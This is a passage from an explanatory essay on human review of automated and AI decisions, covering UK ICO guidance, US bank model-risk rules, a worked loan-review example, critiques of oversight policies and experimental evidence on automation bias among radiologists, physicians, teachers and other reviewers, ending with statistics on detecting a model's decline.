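The ICO expects a reviewer to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because the designer works long before anyone applies it to a real person. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager is meaningfully involved because they review the records before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO does not consider bank staff meaningfully involved when an algorithm sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayments and staff look at a case only if the customer complains.

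These criteria describe what the reviewer does before she decides, so she can meet them while agreeing with an accurate model almost every time. The organisation must still be able to show that she did the work, and the ICO says it should record how she was involved. Earlier guidance from the ICO and its European counterpart also expected reviewers to "weigh-up" and "interpret" a recommendation and to consider additional factors. Considering additional factors may be more useful for catching errors. The child welfare workers who corrected wrong risk scores knew what the caller had alleged, which was not among the model's inputs.

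The guidance does not seem to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.

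### Rejected applicants whom nobody reviewed

Alongside the draft guidance, the ICO published findings on recruitment, based on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager saw the scores and selected the candidates. The ICO concluded that in practice many of the decisions were solely automated.

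In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate and can read all their answers. She reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. One hiring round can therefore have human involvement in decisions to advance candidates but not in decisions to reject them.

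A manager who reads only the candidates the tool recommends can't catch its wrong rejections, as with the blank screen in the CT example. The finding also makes it harder to interpret the survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never reject anyone without human review, because many could have honestly counted a glance as a review.

The ICO does not say how many employers had each problem, and those who volunteer to talk to a regulator may not be typical. But employers have a clear incentive to skip low-scoring candidates. A manager who spent five minutes on each of 1,000 applications would need 83 hours, or more than two working weeks, and employers buy these tools largely to avoid that work. The ICO says they must either involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's decision or admit that the process is automated and provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

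### Effective challenge in US banks

US bank regulators have a longer tradition of guidance on how to question models. The best-known document is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. People who had not built the model had better incentives to criticise it, especially if the bank's pay and culture supported them. They also needed the technical skill to find problems and enough standing for managers to act on their findings.

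On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge, which still requires expertise, independence and the influence to bring about change. Challenge should continue throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring. The guidance also encourages people who use a model to question its methods, particularly when its results surprise them.

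Other parts of the new guidance are looser. The 2011 version called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing depend on the model and its purpose. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

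SR 11-7 also told banks to track overrides and examine the reasons for them. If overrides were frequent, or if they consistently improved on the model's results, the model probably needed revision. The monitoring section of SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, which can show that the model has got worse, but it does not mention overrides. A bank that only made this comparison could miss what its loan officers had noticed about particular kinds of applicant.

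SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI carries out a series of actions with limited supervision.) A loan officer might see a default score from a statistical model next to a language model's summary of the applicant's bank statements. The guidance covers the score but not the summary, even if an error in the summary leads her to the wrong decision. Banks must still decide for themselves how to control such tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says regulators plan to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

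### Reviewing one loan application

These texts do not specify how a reviewer should handle an individual case. The procedure below is one way to combine them. In this invented example, a bank refuses loans when its model estimates the probability of default at above 15%. The model estimates 18% for a self-employed applicant and recommends refusal.

1. *Form a view.* The loan officer reads the application and bank statements before she opens the score. She writes down that she would probably approve the loan. None of the legal texts requires this order, but the note gives her something to compare with the recommendation.
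2. *Check the inputs.* She compares the data that the model used with the applicant's documents. The applicant changed banks five months ago, and the model has counted the seven months before that as months without income. The officer has the data corrected, and the new score is 13%.
3. *Read the score and its uncertainty.* The new score is below the limit, but a small calibration error would matter. With a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of +0.2, the true risk would be 15.4%. She looks up when the bank last checked the model's calibration for self-employed people.
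4. *Seek contrary evidence.* She now wants to approve the loan, so she looks for reasons to refuse it. The statements show a monthly car payment that is missing from the application. She asks about it, and the applicant proves that it replaced an earlier payment of the same size, which the application did include.
5. *Decide.* She approves the loan. To do so, she needs the authority to act on her judgement without a penalty for departing from the original recommendation.
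6. *Record the reasons.* She notes her first view, both scores, the data error, the car payment and her decision. An entry that said only "score too high" would not help anyone find the fault.
7. *Escalate patterns.* Anyone who has recently changed banks could have the same problem. She reports it to the team responsible for the model, which can search for other applicants, correct their data and decide whether to suspend automatic scoring in the meantime.

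The last step can do far more good than the override. If the officer corrected only her own cases, applicants with less careful officers would still get the wrong scores. She is also well placed to find this kind of fault, because she sees the documents behind the data, while the model team may see only a column of incomes.

A reviewer also needs to know what would make a recommendation wrong. Of the applicants to whom a well-calibrated model gives an 18% chance of default, 82% would repay. The bank still refuses them because a default costs it much more than it earns from a repaid loan. A 15% limit makes sense if the ratio is about 5.7 to 1. If the officer approved everyone she thought likely to repay, she would be rejecting the bank's policy instead of correcting the model. Her task is to find out whether 18% is the right estimate for this applicant.

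In a benefit case, a reviewer would have to be stricter about what the score can prove. The law sets the conditions for a benefit, such as income below a certain level, and a claimant who meets them is entitled to it even if a model rates her a high fraud risk. The score can justify checking her claim more closely, but it isn't evidence that she lied. A reviewer who suspects fraud should look for innocent explanations, such as an employer who reported the same wages twice.

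### The applicant's right to contest

A reviewer challenges a decision inside the organisation, before the organisation applies it. The affected person usually learns of the decision afterwards and may want to contest it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which is part of taking the decision, from human intervention, which a person can request after a solely automated decision. Spot checks can't replace intervention, because the right to intervention belongs to the affected person, who decides when to use it.

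Article 22C requires four safeguards for significant automated decisions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For a refused loan, the ICO suggests she might need to know which data the system processed, what period they covered and which risk factors it identified. The applicant in the example could then have pointed out the missing months herself. The person who reconsiders the case should have the original data, her new evidence and the authority to change the decision. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

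These safeguards do not apply if a reviewer was meaningfully involved in the original decision, so an employer that adds real human review no longer has to offer candidates a second look under Article 22C. Candidates may be worse off if the reviewer is conscientious but rarely catches errors, since meaningful involvement depends on how she works, not on her results. Other routes may remain open, such as discrimination claims or appeals to a benefits tribunal. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act provides for an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, even when a person made them. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but does not give applicants a right to have a person reconsider.

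Complaints can reveal faults in a system, and the ICO recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions that people contest. This rate can differ from the system's error rate. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 20% of those wrongly refused contest the decision and 5% of the others do, the organisation receives 65 requests. If reviewers then reverse 16 of the 20 wrong refusals and one of the 45 correct ones, they have changed 26% of the contested decisions, although only 10% of all refusals were wrong, and 84 wrong refusals still stand. Wrong approvals will hardly ever appear in these figures because the people who benefit have no reason to complain.

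### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. Green, who also co-wrote the earlier study in which online participants predicted defendants' risk, surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot do what the policies require.

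He then argues that the rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer critics of an inaccurate or discriminatory algorithm by promising that an official will check every recommendation. It can then adopt a tool that it could not have defended on its merits, and blame the official when something goes wrong. For example, in Eric Loomis's case in 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing, although its maker kept the method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to weigh the score against other information.

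Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies by making them justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they deploy the algorithm. Green wants the public to then be able to review and approve these justifications. The AI Act requires deployers to appoint trained reviewers with authority, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require deployers to publish how many wrong recommendations those reviewers catch.

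Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains how the reviewer can end up with the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system's reputation by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little control over. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A control-room light showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. Elish argues that the operators took much of the blame for an accident that the plant's design had helped cause.

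The loan officer could be in the same position. If the bank had shown her only the final score, she could not have noticed that months of income were missing, but she would still have signed the refusal.

One reply to such failures is to improve oversight rather than reduce it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions for the role. A clerk who must approve hundreds of cases a day without access to the underlying records lacks at least the first two, so we can infer little from her failure about what a better-placed reviewer could do.

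Giving reviewers authority without enough time can make the crumple zone worse. An official who can formally override every recommendation but has only two minutes for each case is easier to blame than one who has no power to override. The AI Act's requirement of "necessary support" could be read to include enough time, and the ICO's criteria would be hard to meet without it, but neither sets a maximum caseload. An organisation could protect its reviewers by limiting their caseloads, giving them the source documents and recording what each could see when deciding.

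Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that people can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, slowing a process down or treating the affected person with dignity. A benefits officer who listens to a claimant may be worth having even if she never improves on the model's accuracy. But an agency that keeps her for this reason can't also cite her presence as proof that someone will catch the model's mistakes.

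Green's case is strongest against agencies that use a reviewer to excuse a tool they have not tested. It is weaker where a regulator checks what reviewers do, as the ICO did when it declined to accept a manager's click as a human decision. His claim about legitimacy is hard to test because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have abandoned if they could not have promised human review. The claim that people cannot do the job is easier to test, because researchers can give reviewers recommendations known to be wrong and count how many they correct.

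## Whether reviewers catch individual wrong recommendations

When researchers mix wrong recommendations with right ones, reviewers correct from about a fifth to about four fifths of the wrong ones. Radiologists reading ambiguous scans tend to be near the bottom of that range, and people comparing a number with a printed table are near the top. Most of these experiments use simulated advice so that the researchers can control when it is wrong. They measure how people respond to errors but not how often current models make them.

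### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a simulated system that they believed was an AI. For each mammogram they chose a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how strongly a mammogram suggests cancer. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

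The table's last column applies the break-even formula, c/(c + f), to the study's results. It gives the model accuracy above which review by these readers would do more harm than good.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
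| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. They still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Of the 40 suggestions, 70% were right. These readers were slightly more accurate than the suggestions, at about 71%, and the other two groups were less accurate than the suggestions.

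The inexperienced readers corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and changed about a fifth of the right ones to wrong answers. They may have doubted more of the wrong suggestions than they corrected, since they could have replaced some with another wrong category.

The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no group that worked unaided, so we can't tell how much of the fall in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% was due to wrong advice. If inexperienced readers would have scored 60% by themselves, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

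*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a mammography pilot in which radiologists could choose whether to consult an AI that was right 73% of the time. They made correct decisions 61% of the time when they did not consult it, 78% when it gave them a right suggestion and 28% when it gave them a wrong one. On those figures, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy about twice as much as a right one raised it. But the radiologists may have consulted the AI on harder cases, so the 61% is an imperfect baseline. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time.

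*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI marks. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI falsely marked harmless features that resemble aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, the study can't establish that experts are unaffected by false marks, and the mammography results suggest that they aren't.

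The errors above all involve a system pointing to the wrong answer, but a system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from the UK's breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but its result is consistent with the omission errors that Skitka found in the flight simulator.

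### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Doctors with this training might be expected to catch more of AI's errors.

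Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half the physicians received the model's suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received unchanged suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%.

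These averages differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the trial reports an effect of 14.0 points because it uses a statistical model to adjust for other influences on the scores. Suppose the physicians who received flawed advice happened to be slightly better diagnosticians and would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others with equally good advice. The raw gap would then understate the harm by 2.4 points, and adjusting for ability would bring it to 14.0. Chance differences of this size are easy to get with 22 people in each group. Adjustment also widened the gap in the share of cases in which physicians put the correct diagnosis first, from 14.4 points to 18.3. The conclusion doesn't depend much on whether the raw or adjusted figure is used, since the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points and includes the raw gap.

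Both figures understate the effect of the flawed advice because they average over six cases, only three of which were affected. Physicians who received unchanged advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received flawed advice on three cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaffected cases, and all six were equally difficult, the second group was right on about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That is well above the rates for the radiologists in the mammography experiment. Some of the difference may come from physicians who never opened the suggestions.

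The trial shows that the course did not make physicians immune to wrong recommendations. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover. If those six left for reasons related to their performance, the comparison could be slightly biased in either direction.

### Automation bias or false information?

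Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of false information from any source. A physician who receives a confident wrong answer from a senior colleague may also diagnose less accurately. Both groups in the trial received their advice from ChatGPT, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of receiving it from AI.

A further control group could settle this. Its members would receive identical flawed suggestions but believe that an experienced physician had written them. If their scores fell as far as those of the physicians who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, the trial would have shown only that people follow bad advice. If their scores fell less, the difference would be the part due to automation. A fourth group, given correct suggestions that they also believed a physician had written, would show whether believing that a person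 wrote the advice affects scores by itself.

Teaching people how models fail might help if they defer specifically to machines. But if they defer to any plausible answer that reaches them before they have finished thinking, this training would not address the cause, and a second opinion from a colleague would carry some of the same risk.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested how advice affected diagnoses by 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts prepared all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice made both the radiologists and the other physicians less accurate, and the supposed source made no significant difference.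 The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

In the same study, about 28% of radiologists correctly diagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, about 28% diagnosed neither, and the remaining 44% got one right. This implies a catch rate of about 50%. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got neither, for a catch rate of about 38%. Here too there was no unaided group, so the physicians might have missed some of these diagnoses even without the advice.

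In the closest test of the objection, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given this grade and others that an algorithm had. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so any teacher could work out the fair grade. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the suggested grade was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the same grade was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

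The suggested grade was always three points off. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair one.

| Suggested grade | Average error, human label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

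When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought an algorithm had made it. The reported increase is 22%, again based on an adjusted difference; the raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label had no detectable effect, but the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. When the researchers analysed both kinds of error together, however, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

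These results mostly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument. Teachers who thought the suggested grade came from a colleague still left almost half of the harsh error and nearly two thirds of the lenient one uncorrected, and the AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points to the remaining harsh error. Some of the remaining error may have nothing to do with the suggested grade. Several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or a family's situation into account, and such teachers may not want to give a 2. Because every teacher saw a suggested grade, the study doesn't show how many would have given the fair grade without one.

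But the extra error for harsh grades is hard to explain by false information alone, since the information was identical. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness in an algorithm as a sign of competence, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the effect itself. Teachers answered the questions about competence after grading, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that they trusted it more.

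The effect of a label also seems to depend on whether the advice is correct. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the X-ray experiment, gave physicians only correct advice and found that they were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. In the face-judging task described earlier, an AI label roughly doubled how often people changed their answers. If an AI label generally makes people more likely to follow advice, it will help them when the advice is right and harm them when it is wrong, so this deference to machines would not be an error in itself.

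The objection is weaker when the AI fails to mark something. The screening readers who missed cancers that the AI had not marked were not told anything false. They presumably searched less carefully because they expected the system to prompt them. Arguably, though, a screen without prompts amounts to a false claim that nothing is there, and a reader might relax just as much if a colleague had already checked the scan. Swapping labels in an experiment with unmarked cancers would test this, but the experiments described here swapped labels only on explicit advice.

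### Checking figures against a document

Diagnosis requires judgement, so reviewers may have no way to prove a recommendation wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which reviewers could prove an error. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online, saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, together with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. With the rules on the screen, they had to judge whether the value was correct for a given year and "scope", a category that separates a company's direct emissions from those of the electricity it buys and those of its suppliers and customers.

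The researchers wrote the values themselves, using kinds of errors that a real language model had made on similar tables. Everyone checked ten tables, and the analysis uses the last seven, four of which had wrong values. People caught some kinds of errors more often than others.

| Error in the extracted value | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits or another value not in the table | 82% |
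| Value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that breaks one of the reporting rules | 31% |

Participants could catch an altered digit just by looking for the number in the table. A value that broke a reporting rule was in the table and looked right, so only someone who understood the rule could tell it was wrong. Participants also rejected correct values because they lacked this kind of understanding. In one table, only 21% accepted the AI's correct value, which they could recognise as correct only if they knew there are two ways to measure emissions from purchased electricity. Each kind of error appeared in very few tables, so some of the differences may be due to how hard those particular tables were.

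People spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong values and 55 seconds on tables with right ones, and they took the same time whether their answer was correct or incorrect. An organisation that looked for unusually quick approvals would therefore have had trouble finding the mistakes.

About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. They didn't assign people their attitudes, so something else sceptics share, such as a habit of reading closely, could explain the result. Scepticism would also be less useful with a better model. More than half of the values in these seven tables were wrong,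 which favoured people who readily rejected them.

The researchers randomly varied what happened when someone flagged an error. Half the participants only had to mark the value as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra work led people to flag fewer values, so they let more wrong ones through but rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, though this difference disappeared after adjustment. The extra work seems to have changed how readily people overrode values (their criterion) more than how well they told right values from wrong ones (their sensitivity). The drop in flagging is a concern for a manager who wants as many errors as possible flagged, even though overall accuracy did not fall.

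Two other changes had no clear effect. Offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the bonus was small or because people were already trying. Making the first three values all wrong rather than all right also made no difference, so three visible errors in a row did not make participants more wary. This is surprising because people often say that early mistakes destroy trust in a machine.

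### Reviewers who did better

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from a court task that used a real AI system. If a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which awards the money without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

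Researchers built an assistant, based on the language model GPT-4.1, that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. The students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Averaged over seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time, students alone 88.4% and students with the assistant 93.7%. Students with the assistant were also about a quarter faster than those without it.

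Worledge and colleagues report that these students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Each group made about 1,400 decisions on individual requirements, and the assistant was wrong on roughly 100 of them. If students corrected more than half of those errors, they fixed at least 50. But their final answers contained only about 14 fewer errors than the assistant's, so they must also have changed 35 or more right recommendations to wrong ones. These numbers are approximate because they come from rounded figures. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

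Students also showed some over-reliance on the assistant. On the requirements that it got wrong, students who could see its recommendation tended to do slightly worse than students who could not. They gained much more from its right recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. Serious defects were rare, so there is little evidence on the errors that matter most. On cases that the court should have rejected outright, unaided students got 8 of 11 decisions right and assisted students got 9 of 11. On cases in which the court should have reduced the amount, unaided students got 11 of 18 right and assisted students got 17 of 18.

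In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two trivia tournaments with 23 skilled, experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI agents. The players could observe the AI systems they worked with for hours. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score, before giving a final answer. The questions were meant to be hard for both people and machines.

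The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have given 59.4%, and always picking the better one would have given 77.6%. When a team's first answer was right, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. When its first answer was wrong and an AI offered a right one, it failed to adopt the right answer 3.9% of the time. The teams therefore under-relied on the AI slightly more than they over-relied on it.

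These two percentages make the teams look better at catching errors than they were. The 1.7% is a share of all cases in which the team started out right, including those in which the AIs agreed with it and it had no wrong advice to resist. It also leaves out cases in which the team didn't start with a right answer. In about half of all decisions, the players had no answer or weren't confident in it, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so teams accepted a wrong answer in roughly 13% of all decisions, most of which the 1.7% does not include.

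The players also did much worse than these averages in some situations. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. Agreement was usually a good guide in this tournament, which made it dangerous when it was misleading. A hospital that used two models trained on similar data could have the same problem, because the models would probably make some of the same mistakes.

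In the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. The court and trivia studies are exceptions, because the AI was stronger in both and the combination did at least as well. The pooled results don't show that reviewers usually miss errors, since a team can also do worse than the AI by rejecting good advice. In one trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases, while physicians scored only 76% with access to it and 74% without.

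### Why the results differ so much

The next table compares the experiments where possible. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the published results. The last column counts every correct final answer, including those from people who may not have looked at the advice.

| Study | Reviewers | Share of recommendations that were wrong | Correct answers when the recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
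| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists, inexperienced to very experienced | 30% | 20% to 46% |
| *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* | Radiologists | 27% | 28% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Other physicians and radiologists | 25% | about 38% and 50% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | AI-trained physicians | 50% | about 62% |
| Beck and colleagues | Members of the public | 57% | 31% to 82%, by type of error |
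| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | about 7% | more than half |

Whether reviewers catch a wrong recommendation probably depends most on how easily they can check it. In the emissions task, the same people caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. Members of the public who could look up a number did better than experienced radiologists who had to decide how suspicious a shadow was. The court assistant supplied the quotations that students needed to check its claims. In the chest X-ray task, wrong advice was especially harmful when the problem was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where physicians often miss it anyway.

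An easy check corrects mistakes only if people carry it out and act on the result. The Greek teachers had the answer key in front of them. They could also compromise, which a reviewer facing a yes/no decision cannot do. A teacher who thought the work deserved an 8 could give it a 7 out of respect for the original grade. Reviewers deciding the length of a prison sentence or the size of a benefit can also correct a mistake only halfway.

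Expertise helps when it makes the AI's recommendations easier to check. More experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better in both the mammography and aneurysm studies, and radiologists did better on chest X-rays than physicians who read them less often. But teachers who described themselves as good with technology, and those with postgraduate degrees, were among those who deferred most to harsh AI grades, though the differences between subgroups were uncertain. Skill at a task can also make people too confident in their own answers, which led some of the strongest trivia teams to pass up good advice.

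The frequency of errors limits how far any of these figures apply to real work. Someone who sees wrong advice in a quarter or half of all cases has much more reason to be suspicious than a clinician whose system is wrong 3% of the time. As the earlier calculations showed, the clinician is right to override her system less often, so her catch rate could be lower than the experiments suggest even if she is just as skilled. It could also be higher, because participants in an online study have no patient to worry about and researchers may choose errors that are more convincing than a real model's. The court study had the most realistic error rate, and students still caught most mistakes, but the mistakes were also easy to check, so the study can't isolate the effect of rare errors.

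The evidence on time is mostly indirect, since none of these experiments randomly varied how long reviewers had. In the emissions study, people who spent more time caught more errors, after adjusting for other differences, but also rejected more correct values. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, and flawed advice still misled them. More time seems to help most when there is something to look up. The law students had more than twice as long as the court's own staff usually get, and Worledge and colleagues warn that people with only four minutes may review less thoroughly. Shorter reviews would make unaided staff less accurate, which could increase the benefit of the assistant, but would also leave less time to check the passages it cites and notice when it is wrong.

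## Whether reviewers notice that a system has got worse

A reviewer can catch a wrong recommendation by looking closely at one case. To notice that the system has become less accurate, she has to know roughly how often it used to be wrong, keep track of how often it is wrong now, and decide whether the difference is due to chance. One case can't show this, because even a good system makes mistakes and a bad one is often right. A radiologist who is good at spotting missed bleeds may still be unable to tell a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, because she sees too few cases and learns the correct diagnosis in even fewer.

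### How many cases it takes

Suppose a manager suspects that a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, and she has a sample of cases to which she knows the right answers. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and she wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of cases she needs is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

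Here p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve for a one-sided 5% test and for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall. The formula gives 69 cases, in which the model would make about 7 mistakes at its old accuracy and about 14 at its new one. If the manager raised the alarm at 12 or more mistakes, her false alarm rate would be about 4%, and she would detect the fall about three times in four. That is slightly below her 80% target because mistakes come in whole numbers.

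| Fall in accuracy | Known outcomes needed | Decisions needed if one outcome in ten becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | about 9 | about 90 |
| 90% to 80% | about 69 | about 690 |
| 90% to 85% | about 250 | about 2,500 |
| 95% to 93% | about 820 | about 8,200 |

The change in the last row means 40% more mistakes, though it may look trivial. If a fall from 90% to 80% affects only a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, the 690 decisions become 6,900.

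The last column also assumes that the known outcomes are a random tenth of all outcomes, but a bank that learns outcomes only for the people it lent to would not have a random sample.

An individual reviewer has less evidence than the manager. In a team of ten who share 690 decisions equally, each reviewer handles 69 cases and learns the outcome of about 7. She would see an average of 0.7 mistakes before the fall and 1.4 after it, with a 21% chance of seeing none after it.

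She can get some evidence without knowing outcomes by tracking how often she disagrees with the model. Suppose she is right 80% of the time by herself, the decision is yes or no, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. She would disagree with a model that is right 90% of the time in 26% of cases, and with one that is right 80% of the time in 32%. By the same formula, that rise takes about 345 decisions to detect, half the 690. But this method works only if she forms her own view of each case before she sees the recommendation and somebody counts the disagreements. The rise could also mean that the cases had become harder or that she had got worse.

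### Heart sounds from a failing system

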